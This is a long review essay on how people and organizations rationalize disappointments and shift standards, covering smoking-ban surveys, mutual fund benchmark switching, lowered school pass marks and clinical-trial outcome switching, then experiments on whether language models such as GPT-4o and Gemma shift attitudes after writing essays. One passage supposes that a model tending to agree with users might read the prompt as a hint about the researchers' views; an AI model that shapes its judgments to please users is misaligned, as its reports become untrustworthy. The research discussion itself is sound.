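Rationalization is harder to separate from learning over longer periods. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers before and after the implementation of smoke-free legislation in Scotland* reports surveys of bar staff. Before the ban, 59 percent of those who smoked agreed that it would hurt business in bars, and afterwards only 22 percent agreed that it had. They could see how busy their bars were, so this change looks like learning. The share of them who called the ban unfair to smokers fell only from 44 to 36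 percent, and the average shift in their views on this question was not statistically reliable. Staff who didn't smoke barely changed their view of whether it was unfair.

*Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions of the impact* surveyed 220 Irish bar workers about a smoking ban. The share who thought such a ban was needed to protect workers' health rose from three-quarters before it to over 90 percent afterward. More of them also came to agree that it kept customers away, although a simple account of rationalization might predict that they would persuade themselves it had no drawbacks. They may have noticed how much better it felt to work in clean air.

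Both surveys suggest that people revise their beliefs about what a policy does more readily than their sense of what is fair. The evidence on lasting attitudes is mixed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, while its decision on same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift. Opinion on both could have been changing for other reasons.

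### A lottery for training places

In 2010, two charities offered women from certain New Delhi slums a subsidized six-month course in stitching and tailoring, and a public lottery determined which applicants got a place. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, had 121 of the applicants play two games before the lottery and again in 2011, five months after the course ended. Of these women, 82 had won a place and 39 had not. Winning a place changed the women's options a lot, since a separate evaluation found that the course raised their monthly income by 150 percent relative to the women who missed out.

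One game measured willingness to take risks. Each woman received 50 rupees and could bet any part of it on an even chance of getting back four times her stake. In the other game, the women had a minute to fill small bags with beans. Before starting, each chose between a fixed 4 rupees a bag and a competitive rate, which paid 16 rupees a bag if she filled at least as many as a randomly chosen opponent and nothing otherwise. She also guessed how many bags she would fill.

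Dasgupta and colleagues found no reliable change in risk taking or competitiveness, whether or not the women took the course, and concluded that these preferences are stable. But the study included so few women that it could have missed a considerable change. The shift towards the competitive rate was about 5 percentage points larger among the women who took the course, with a margin of error from roughly 20 points smaller to 30 points larger.

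The women did become less overconfident. In 2010 they expected to fill nearly three times as many bags as they managed, and in 2011 a little over twice as many. This happened in both groups, so the course cannot be the main cause. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute it to learning, since all the women had tried a similar task the year before.

The study was also a limited test of whether preferences are stable. Dasgupta and colleagues follow George Stigler and Gary Becker, economists who argued in 1977 that apparent changes in taste are responses to changed circumstances. On that view, women who took the course could have chosen differently in 2011 because their circumstances had changed, even if their tastes had not. Only a change among the women who missed out could have contradicted the theory.

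The study is even less informative about sour grapes. The course widened some women's options, and the games measured general traits rather than opinions of something a woman had hoped for and lost. The most relevant women here are the 39 who applied and lost the draw. Losing a draw taught them nothing about tailoring, so if they came to want a place less, learning could not explain the change. If a charity held its draws in two rounds, a researcher could ask the losers of the first round how much they would value a place next year, and ask the same of applicants still waiting for the second.

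## How organizations change their yardsticks after poor results

Unlike most disappointed people, organizations usually leave a written record of their goals. A state publishes the pass mark for its school tests, a mutual fund names the stock index it hopes to beat, and doctors running a clinical trial register in advance what they will measure.

### Cheating, chasing the figure and moving the mark

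Suppose a state wants 70 percent of the pupils in every school to pass a mathematics test, and in one school only 55 percent are likely to.

If a school falls short of a target that 70 percent of pupils pass a mathematics test, its staff could falsify the results. State investigators reported in 2011 that teachers and principals in Atlanta had corrected pupils' answers on state tests. Staff could also change how they teach. The target was meant to encourage extra mathematics lessons, but teachers may instead drill pupils on the kinds of question that come up every year, or concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark and neglect the weakest. Or state officials could lower the pass mark so that 70 percent pass without any change in their answers.

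Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It applies most directly to falsifying scores and drilling pupils for the test, which leave the pass mark the same but make the scores a less accurate measure of what pupils know. When officials lower the pass mark instead, the scores may be as accurate as before.

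An investigator can detect falsification from erasures on the answer sheets, drilling from a second test that nobody prepared for, and a lowered pass mark from a record of the old one. The officials may have lowered the pass mark openly and for a good reason, so the investigator also has to find out whether they announced the change and why they made it.

### Mutual funds that change their benchmark

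A mutual fund pools the money of many investors. The managers of an active fund choose stocks and charge a fee for trying to beat the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the fund to show its past returns next to those of at least one suitable index, called its benchmark.

Suppose a fund has returned 6 percent a year for ten years while its benchmark returned 7 percent. An investor who put in $10,000 has about $17,900, and would have had about $19,700 if the fund had matched its benchmark. The fund company now switches to an index that returned 5 percent, which would have produced about $16,300. The next prospectus shows the fund beating its benchmark by one percentage point a year over the decade, although the investor still has $17,900.

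The switch helps the company only if it can apply the new index to past years in place of the 7 percent index. A fund had to show its previous benchmark for only one year after a change, according to *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which the finance professors Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi summarize their own research.

Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts*, collected benchmarks by hand from funds' prospectuses. They found that fund companies tend to add indexes with lower past returns and drop those with higher ones, which makes the funds' past performance look materially better. This is most common among funds with high fees, funds sold through brokers, and funds that have performed poorly and from which investors are withdrawing money. After the change, these funds attract more money but continue to underperform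 their peers.

Mullally and Rossi's blog summary gives figures from a 2022 draft, so the final ones may differ. In that draft, 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmarks at least once between 2006 and 2018. The indexes they added had returned less than the ones they already used, by 0.83 percentage points over one year, 2.39 over five and 4.81 over ten. If the longer gaps are totals, as they seem to be, they come to about half a point a year. A gap that size could turn a fund that narrowly trails its index into one that narrowly beats it. Funds that changed benchmarks took in $70 million more over the next five years than funds that did not.

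The size of the gap has varied between drafts. *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance* (Swedroe, 2022), which summarizes a 2021 draft, gives the ten-year difference as 6.12 points instead of 4.81. The direction is the same in both drafts and is better established than the exact size. It is less certain that the switch caused the $70 million, because a company that changes a fund's benchmark may also start advertising the fund more heavily.

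Estimates of how often funds change their benchmarks depend on which changes are counted. Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* (2024) reports that another research team found 662 changes among 3,706 funds, so at most 18 percent of those funds made one. Mullally and Rossi's draft implies more than 2,300 changes in a smaller set of funds. Mullally and Rossi may have counted every index added or dropped, while the other team counted only changes of the main one.

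A company may also change a benchmark because the old one was wrong. A fund that buys small companies, for example, should not compare itself with an index of large ones. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of diversified US stock funds named an index that did not match the stocks they held, and that investors still put money into funds that beat the index they named. Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, the published version of the study with 662 changes, found that the share of fund assets held by funds with mismatched benchmarks fell from 45 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2020, mainly because specialized funds switched to indexes that matched their style.

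Correcting an unsuitable index could even explain why the new indexes had done worse. If small companies have a bad decade, a fund that buys them looks bad beside an index of large companies, and its managers have good reason to notice that the comparison is unfair. They would then switch, rightly, to an index with lower returns. In the 2022 draft, Mullally and Rossi tested this by comparing the new indexes with those that best matched the funds' holdings. They found an even larger gap, so on average the fund companies had picked indexes that were easier to beat than the best match. Chen and colleagues are probably right about many specialized funds, and Mullally and Rossi about many struggling ones.

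In 2022 the SEC tightened its definition of a suitable index, and since mid-2024 every stock fund has had to show one that represents the overall market. Many funds changed their benchmarks to comply, so a count of changes in those years will include many unrelated to poor results. Mullally and Rossi had proposed a more direct remedy, making funds compare each year's return with the index they cited that year.

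### Pass marks in state school tests

Just as a fund company chooses what to compare its returns with, American state officials choose how many correct answers count as a pass on school tests. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required every state to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to bring all of them to a "proficient" level by 2014. Schools that fell behind faced penalties. But each state chose its own test and decided what "proficient" meant, so officials who set a higher pass mark would have to account for more failing schools.

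The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, compares states' pass marks using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that a sample of pupils takes in every state. Schools face no penalties over NAEP, so few teachers prepare pupils for it. For each state, the agency finds the share of pupils who pass the state test, then looks up the NAEP score that the same share reach.

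Suppose half of a state's pupils pass its reading test, and the state's NAEP scores follow a bell curve with an average of 220 and a standard deviation of 35. Half of the pupils score above 220, so the state's pass mark is equivalent to 220. Two years later, 61 percent pass. If the average NAEP score is still 220, the pass mark has fallen to the equivalent of about 210, because 61 percent of pupils score above that. If the average has risen to 230, the pass mark is still equivalent to 220 and the pupils read better. The state would report the same 61 percent pass rate in both cases.

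In 2009 the agency reported that 15 states had lowered their standards in at least one subject and grade between 2005 and 2007, while eight had raised at least one. This fits the idea that officials were easing the pressure on schools but does not prove it, because the agency did not measure why the standards changed. A pass mark can also appear to fall if pupils start trying harder on the state test but not on NAEP.

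Officials sometimes raise the pass mark instead of lowering it. Most states raised their standards during the 2010s, many of them when they adopted the Common Core, a set of shared expectations for what pupils should learn. The federal government was releasing states from the 2014 deadline at the time, so a high pass mark carried less risk for the officials who set it.

Pupils' scores then fell during the pandemic, and several states changed their pass marks again. In Oklahoma, the share of third-graders rated proficient in reading rose from 29 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024, mostly because the pass mark had dropped. The education department did not announce the change along with the results. The commission that approves the marks returned to stricter ones in 2025. Wisconsin lowered its marks and renamed its categories in 2024. Legislators passed a bill to restore the old standards,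 but the governor vetoed it in 2025. In Illinois, where new marks took effect in 2025, the share of pupils rated proficient in English rose from about two-fifths to just over half. Virginia, whose reading standards had been among the lowest in the federal comparison, voted in 2025 to raise its marks in stages.

Officials can have good reasons to change a pass mark. When a state changes its curriculum, it needs a new test, and a panel of teachers usually has to judge how many questions a barely proficient student should get right. Illinois officials said that some students classed as failing under the old marks went on to do well in college courses. If so, the old standard was a bad measure of readiness for college. NAEP's "Proficient" level is also set high on purpose, and the federal agency warns that it does not mean working at grade level, so a state can reasonably set a lower standard.

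Officials who think a new mark is better can easily avoid misleading anyone by publishing the same year's results under both marks, so that parents can see how much of a rise came from pupils doing better. Whether or not the new standard was sensible, the Oklahoma figures misled people because they appeared next to the previous year's as if the two were comparable.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

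Researchers who test a drug usually register their outcomes, the results they intend to measure, before the trial begins. Outcome switching means reporting results on outcomes other than the registered ones, which makes it easier to find a success by luck. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference on any one outcome. If a trial measures thirteen unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will show such a difference is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. Outcomes in real trials are related, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who can choose among them afterwards is still much more likely to find a difference than one who must stick to the first choice.

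Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the plan the researchers had filed before the trial started. Three people usually checked each report, and checking one took between one and seven hours.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 percent) had discrepancies between the planned and reported outcomes. The trial researchers correctly reported 76 percent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added, without saying so, 365 outcomes that were not in their plans, an average of 5.4 per trial.

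The 87 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the average trial had about twelve secondary outcomes and leaving out one of them was enough to count as a discrepancy. More worryingly, researchers in 13 of the 67 trials either left out a planned primary outcome or no longer presented it as primary.

Goldacre and colleagues did not check whether the switches made the treatments look better, but some earlier researchers had. A 2015 review covered 27 studies of the same problem, and in the median study 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In eight of those studies, the investigators checked how switching affected the results and found that it favored statistically significant outcomes in half the trials. They could not check many trials because only the research team knew the results for the missing outcomes.

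Researchers can have sound reasons to change an outcome. A blood test may turn out to be unreliable halfway through a trial, or too few patients may return for the final scan. The CONSORT guidelines, which all five journals endorse, therefore allow changes as long as the report lists them and gives the reasons. Goldacre and colleagues likewise counted a switch as correct if the researchers declared it. Many of the changes may have had innocent reasons, but those reasons do not explain why researchers declared only 13.7 percent of the new outcomes in the 67 trials.

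The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Where no letter appeared, readers could find the original measure only by looking up the trial's registration, which takes several hours per trial, and few readers have that time.

### Leaders who decide that a bad year was a good one

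All three cases involve a yardstick that people outside the organization can look up. Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia's 2012 article "Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback" presents a model of how leaders judge results in their own minds. The model starts from a 1963 theory by the economist Richard Cyert and the organization theorist James March, in which managers compare results with a reference point, such as last year's profit. If the results fall short, they look for the problem and try to fix it.

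Jordan and Audia argue that leaders also want to think well of themselves, and that a poor result threatens their self-image because they are responsible for it. They may then reinterpret the result as satisfactory. Suppose the head of a hotel chain planned to raise profits by 10 percent, but profits fell by 5 percent. She can reorder her goals by deciding that guests' ratings, which went up, were more important than profits this year. She can state the goal more abstractly by saying that the aim was always to be a leader in hospitality. Or she can choose a more favorable comparison, such as a rival whose profits fell by 20 percent.

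These changes roughly match the three terms in the disappointed student's formula. Reordering goals lowers the weight on profit, comparing the chain with a weaker rival lowers the level that counts as good enough, and making the goal more abstract changes the measure. Almost any hotel company can find some way in which it leads, much as Dunning and colleagues' students could find some sense in which they were "sensitive" or "idealistic".

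Under this model, a leader who judges her results satisfactory has no reason to look for what went wrong, so the chain will carry on as before. This differs from the escalation of commitment among Staw's business students. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, Audia says that a person directly at fault sometimes does not see the failure that neutral observers do. Such a person would not need to justify a losing investment, since she would not think it was losing.

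An honest leader might also do all three. An airline that lost money in 2020 was right to compare itself with other airlines rather than with its own 2019 results. A company may learn that ratings predict later profits better than this year's profits do. One way to judge a leader's motive is to look at what she does in good years. If she compares herself with weak rivals only when profits fall, she is probably doing it to look good.

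### Testing the model with two measures

Before the model appeared, Audia and Brion (2006) had tested part of this idea in *Reluctant to change*, where they studied what managers do when two measures of performance disagree and one matters more. They open with a 2004 interview with Michael Eisner, then head of Disney. The interviewer asked why he should not be replaced, given a takeover threat, unhappy board members and a flagging share price. Eisner replied by listing the company's sports network, its theme parks and its balance sheet. He may have been right, but he was judging the company by a different yardstick from the interviewer's.

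Audia and Brion compared two theories with what an unbiased manager would do. In the table, the main measure might be the hotel chain's profits and the secondary measure its guests' ratings.

| | When the main measure is good | When the main measure is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Managers attend to whatever is going wrong | They make more changes if the lesser measure is poor | The lesser measure makes little difference |
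| Managers protect their self-image | The lesser measure makes little difference | They make fewer changes if the lesser measure is good |
| Managers are unbiased | The lesser measure has its usual effect | The lesser measure has the same effect |

An experiment and a field study tested these predictions. In the experiment, participants played a manager and received both measures. Both studies supported the self-image theory. People treated the lesser measure as important only when it showed good results and the main one showed poor results.

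The best evidence against an innocent explanation is that managers seemed to respond to good ratings when profits were poor but ignore poor ratings when profits were good. Good ratings in a year of poor profits could be a sign that profits will recover, so a sensible manager might wait before changing anything. But by the same reasoning, poor ratings in a year of good profits should worry her. The evidence is limited because half of the prediction is that ratings make little difference when profits are good, and a small study can easily seem to confirm that.

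In *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance*, Audia, Brion and Greve (2015) found that when performance was low, participants more often compared their organization with others that were less similar to it and doing worse. Those who did were less likely to see a failure or to make changes. In a second study, participants focused on looking good chose these comparisons more often than participants focused on assessing themselves accurately, so the motive itself seems to affect the choice. However, according to a summary by the business school IESE, participants generally preferred accurate comparisons, and only a minority chose flattering ones even after poor results.

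### Belief or presentation

A company can adopt a new yardstick that nobody in it believes in. The fund managers look like the clearest case of changing a yardstick for the sake of appearance. The companies that switched benchmarks more often sold through brokers, whose customers are less sophisticated investors, according to Mullally and Rossi. In the 2021 draft, as Swedroe describes it, these companies were also more likely to buy extra shares of stocks they already held just before the end of a reporting period, which pushes up the price and the reported return. Someone who does that knows the return would otherwise have been lower. But the person who chooses the benchmark may work in marketing, and the person who picks the stocks may never have thought about the benchmark.

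Medical researchers seem more sincere, or at least more confused. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analyzed replies from researchers whose trials had been criticized. Many contradicted the guidelines, for instance by claiming that outcomes chosen after a trial had started still counted as chosen in advance. Some journal editors made similar mistakes. Editors gain little when an author switches outcomes, so their errors suggest real misunderstanding. The replies are weaker evidence, since the researchers were defending their work in public and would have had reason to make these claims whether or not they believed them.

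The best evidence that people can sincerely adopt a more lenient yardstick comes from the 2015 experiments. Participants judged the poor results less harshly and saw less need for a new strategy, even though they did not have to report their evaluations to an audience. They may have been trying to impress the experimenters, however, and their jobs were not at stake, whereas a real executive has more to protect in both self-image and reputation.

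Executives' decisions are a less reliable guide to their beliefs than they appear. A manager may keep her strategy because she thinks things are going well, or because she knows they are going badly and fears that a change would amount to admitting it.

Researchers could better tell from internal records whether an organization believes in its new yardstick or only presents it to outsiders. If a fund company shows customers the new index but still bases its managers' bonuses on the old one, it does not believe in the new index. If a hotel chain's private budget for next year assumes that good ratings will make up for low profits, its leaders have probably convinced themselves. None of the studies above compared an organization's published measures with its internal ones, and companies seldom let researchers do so.

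An organization's members may come to believe in a new yardstick even if nobody changes their mind, because the membership changes. The staff who remember the 7 percent index leave, the prospectus omits it after a year, and their replacements learn that the fund has always beaten its benchmark. The replacements have no disappointment to protect themselves from. Similarly, a teacher who starts work in a state after it has lowered its pass mark may sincerely tell parents that their child is doing well, even though the child would have failed a few years earlier.

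## Do language models shift their attitudes as people do?

A language model might pass on changed standards without any disappointment of its own, like the new teacher who inherits a lowered pass mark. It learns to continue human writing, in which some people say they never wanted a job they failed to get and others warm to a cause as they argue for it. A model that predicts such writing well may produce the same changes in attitude, even if nothing inside it resembles the discomfort in Festinger's theory.

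A model's "attitude" here means only the rating it gives when someone asks for one. The best-known study adapts the induced-compliance experiment, in which students argue for a view they reject. The experiments below test whether a model's later judgments shift to match what it has already written. This would matter if a model had to describe its own poor result and then judge it, but none of the experiments gives a model a goal and lets it fail.

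### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In the first study of *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. The prompt told GPT-4o it could choose which kind of essay to write but added that one kind would be more useful, as experimenters usually do with students. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked for GPT-4o's "true perceptions" of Putin, regardless of what it had just written. GPT-4o rated his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales.

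GPT-4o's ratings of Putin were higher after favorable essays than after the statistics essays (*d* = 2.16) and lower after hostile ones (*d* = 1.80). In pilot runs, the researchers had noticed that the ratings drifted between days and between accounts. They therefore ran the three kinds of essay in sets of three, on the same account and day, so that the drift would affect all of them equally.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. The prompt offered the choice in half of them and required a particular essay in the other half. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations above or below the average for the whole study.

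| Essay | No choice offered | Choice offered |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Offering a choice increased the shift, relative to the neutral essays, from 0.95 to 1.24 for favorable essays and from 0.81 to 1.09 for hostile ones. The shift without a choice was therefore about three-quarters as large as the shift with one.

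Lehr and colleagues had predicted that offering GPT-4o a choice would make no difference, because a program presumably has no sense of being free. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice and then rated Putin in line with the better arguments, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and favorability. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, since an effect of choosing seems to require someone who chooses. They also wrote that GPT-4o most likely mimics human patterns, and that the results are not evidence of consciousness or free will.

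### Comparing the shift with people's

The *d* values for GPT-4o are much larger than those for people. When GPT-4o had a choice about writing the essay, its answers differed from the neutral condition by 2.75 after favorable essays and 1.83 after hostile ones, compared with 0.26 for students in the 39-laboratory replication. But *d* depends on how much the answers vary, so the figures are not directly comparable. Students disagree with one another about tuition fees, while 150 conversations with GPT-4o are more like asking one student the same question 150 times.

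Comparing shifts in scale points is fairer than comparing *d* values. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a favorable essay than after choosing a hostile one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. If each essay accounts for half of the gap, it moved the rating by 0.75 to 1 point, which is 12 to 17 percent of the distance between the ends of a seven-point scale. Students moved by about half a point on a nine-point scale, or 6 percent. GPT-4o therefore shifted two or three times as far as the students did, compared with seven to ten times as far when measured by *d*. This comparison is still rough because the topics were different. Lehr's team found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

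The effect of choice on GPT-4o is harder to describe as humanlike, because it resembles the results of older studies more than those of the large replication. In the replication, run in 39 laboratories, students whom the experimenter told to write shifted their attitudes as much as students who could refuse. Lehr and colleagues, who include Eddie Harmon-Jones, a defender of dissonance theory, call GPT-4o's shift without a choice atypical of people, but this was true only of the older studies.

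The model may have learned this pattern from textbooks. Decades of writing about psychology describe how writing an essay shifts people's attitudes more when they freely choose to write it, and the prompt used the standard wording of those experiments. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that language is not known to carry cognitive dissonance in the way it carries biases about groups. But a model could reproduce the pattern from published descriptions of dissonance alone.

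The size of the choice effect is also odd if dissonance caused it. Under Festinger's theory, choice should matter most when an essay clashes with the writer's own view, and essays for and against Putin cannot both clash strongly with the same view. Yet choice added almost the same amount to each shift, 0.29 and 0.27. The similar effects would fit the theory if GPT-4o started out close to neutral, as Lehr and colleagues expected, but then neither essay would have caused much conflict.

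### The essay is still in the input

When GPT-4o answered the questions about Putin, the whole essay was still part of its input, whereas a student who has handed in her essay no longer has it in front of her. A language model computes each new word from all the text of the conversation so far (the context window). If that text includes 600 words of praise for Putin, the model is more likely to continue with praise.

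Lehr and colleagues had considered this. They accepted that it might explain some of the shift, but argued that it could not explain why choice made the shift larger.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study three times, adding conversations in which the user, not GPT-4o, supplied the essay. They ran it once through the ordinary chat page, once through the interface that programmers use, and once with the whole exchange in a single message that labelled who had written what. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in all three versions, even when the user had supplied the essay.

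People who only read someone else's essay have nothing to justify, so dissonance is not needed to explain most of GPT-4o's shift. But an effect in both conditions does not prove that authorship is irrelevant, because the shift could still be larger when GPT-4o wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so they did not test the extra third that came with the offer of a choice.

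Critics argue that small and apparently arbitrary changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues did not show that offering a choice is any different. This objection is strong, because with 150 conversations in each condition, a trivial change in wording could easily produce a statistically significant difference, and the two prompts differed in more than one respect. The prompt that offered a choice also explained what the researchers needed and why. A model that tends to agree with its users might take this as a hint about what the researchers think of Putin, although the instruction to give its true perceptions was meant to prevent that.

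Cummins and colleagues also say that the effect of choice cannot rule out the context window, because the context window is a fact about how models work and not a rival hypothesis. That is correct, but it does not count against Lehr and colleagues. Any equivalent of human consistency in a model would also have to operate through the context window, much as human attitudes operate through the brain. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue more generally that people who dismiss models as "just" predictors of the next word should say which capacity the models lack.

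In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only mimicry and had said plainly that the results do not indicate sentience. They also offered new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

On either reading, a model's opinion of something is unreliable in a conversation where it has just written a case for it. A user who wants an opinion unaffected by that case should ask in a new conversation.

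### Hiding a model's earlier answer

Experimenters can delete a model's earlier answer from its input, but they can't make a person forget what she chose a minute ago. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, did this with factual questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, a town in Thailand, is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model answered, a second prompt either showed its answer or replaced it with "xx", and sometimes added advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy that ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, on 2,000 questions.

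Gemma changed its answer 13 percent of the time when the prompt displayed it and 32.5 percent of the time when the prompt hid it. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 39 percent of displayed answers and 85 percent of hidden ones. Without advice, it never changed a displayed answer, and its confidence in that answer rose although it had received no new information.

This design avoids the flaw that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's experiment, where a person's choice reveals a liking that her first rating missed. Gemma made the same kind of first choice in both conditions and only the record of that choice differed, so any liking the choice revealed was present in both.

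Gemma was not blindly copying whatever answer it saw. The researchers tested this by asking it which of two numbers was even and replacing its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was its own.

The most relevant test for the Putin dispute changed only the label, so the second prompt said the earlier answer came from a different model of similar size. Showing that answer then had no detectable effect. Gemma changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time when the earlier one was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. A good reasoner would give more weight to another model's answer, which is partly new evidence, than to its own previous answer, which rests on knowledge it still has.

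Authorship made little difference to whether the Putin ratings shifted, but the effect here depended entirely on it. This may be because an essay contains hundreds of words of argument, which can influence the next answer whoever wrote them. The letter "b" contains no argument, so only the label saying whose answer it was can give it weight. If so, GPT-4o's shift could come mostly from the essay's content, with a smaller contribution from consistency, which might account for the extra third that came with choice.

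Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a "drive for self-consistency". They also suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it, which resembles Bem's self-perception theory. A simpler possibility is that the model has learned to stand by what it has just said because people in written conversations usually do. None of these explanations requires the model to feel discomfort.

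Gemma also overreacted to disagreement when it could not see its earlier answer. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent, so it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows, which in this example would lower it to 37 percent and make the model switch. When the advice agreed with its answer, its confidence moved only slightly more than the rule allows. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept to answers they could see, though o1-preview was tested on only 150 questions per condition.

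### Experiments that would decide between the readings

The same method would work on the Putin experiment. Researchers could delete the essay but keep the rest of the conversation, so that the input still shows that GPT-4o wrote a favorable essay and whether it had a choice. Deleting the whole conversation would be pointless, since nothing in it could then affect the model's ratings.

| Change to the experiment | If the essay's content moves the ratings | If the record of a free act moves them |
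|---|---|---|
| Replace the essay with a placeholder | The shift mostly disappears | Much of the shift remains, especially with a choice |
| Use one identical essay throughout, labeled as the model's own or someone else's | The shift is the same size | The shift is larger for "its own" essay |
| Replace the offer of a choice with other polite wordings | Some of these change the ratings as much as the offer did | Only the offer of a choice has this effect |

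Replacing the essay would be an imperfect test, because the request for a favorable essay would still be in the input and might itself make favorable ratings more likely. The researchers could remove the request too and say only that the model "wrote an essay in favor of Putin". Using the same essay throughout would also control for essay quality better than having another model rate the essays.

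A further test would show whether the pattern has anything to do with a self. The researchers could ask GPT-4o to predict how a student would rate Putin after freely agreeing to write a favorable essay about him, and how another student would rate him after having no choice. If the two predictions differed by as much as GPT-4o's own ratings did, the simplest explanation would be that it has learned a pattern of how people behave and applies it to itself as well as to the students.

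### Other tests for dissonance in models

Other researchers have applied the word "dissonance" to models more loosely. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) had GPT-4o and a smaller version of it write scenarios involving conflicting beliefs, which they gave to Mixtral 8x22B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. A fourth model scored the responses for contradiction (0 to 4), internal consistency (0 to 2), complexity of rationalization (0 to 3) and sensitivity to context (0 to 2). Kundu and Goswami report that the three models contradicted themselves but offered extensive rationalizations.

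It is unclear what a total score on this scale would mean, because Kundu and Goswami treat a high total as a sign of more dissonance, even though high scores for consistency and sensitivity to context are signs of coherence. If the four scores are added, a flawless answer with a sophisticated justification gets 0 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, and a completely contradictory one with no justification gets 4. The test also doesn't compare a model's attitude before and after it acts, so it measures how models write about conflict, not whether their attitudes change.

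In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) tested how four models respond to information that conflicts with their answers. The study used 12 health science claims, ranging in how well established they are, and varied the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. Some models were much easier to persuade than others, but almost nothing persuaded any of them to accept clearly false claims. Lerman calls this a form of cognitive dissonance. It is a weak case of dissonance in Festinger's sense, because the models had not done anything that conflicted with the new information, and changing one's mind in response to good evidence is ordinary learning.

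The most direct test of whether a model reproduces human dissonance from text alone gave mostly negative results. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, simulated three classic experiments with Gemma 2, an older Google model. These were Brehm's choice between products, Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task, and a 1975 study in which people expected to eat a worm. In each simulation Gemma 2 played a participant with a personality, a generation and invented childhood memories. One participant, Priya, spends half an hour turning pegs and then learns she can earn $5 by telling the next person that it was fun.

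When Gemma 2 played the participants without further instructions, their attitudes did not change in any of the experiments. The researchers then wrote scripts based on the theories of Festinger, Aronson and Bem. The Festinger script has the model list the participant's attitudes and beliefs and look for a conflict. If the model finds a serious conflict, the script records that the participant feels uncomfortable, and the model picks a way to resolve the conflict. With any of the three scripts, the simulated participants changed their attitudes much as people had in the original studies.

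The scripted results provide little evidence about Gemma 2, because the script supplied both the discomfort and the instruction to relieve it. They are more useful for finding gaps in the theories, which was Matyas and colleagues' main aim. The researchers had to adjust the simulations by hand until the expected effects appeared, and small details affected the results. For example, every participant at first waited in the same café before the experiment, which caused unplanned conflicts for characters who would not have liked being there.

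Gemma 2's ratings did not change without a script, which counts against the idea that a model trained on human text will automatically rationalize as people do. Gemma 2 may differ from GPT-4o because it is a different model, or because it was playing someone else. Another possible reason is that Priya's lie was one sentence long, while GPT-4o's essay was several hundred words. If the essay's content moves the ratings, a short lie should move them much less.

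### Models as stand-ins for people

Some psychologists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. If that were sound, GPT-4o's response to a choice would be evidence about people. Support for the idea comes partly from a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

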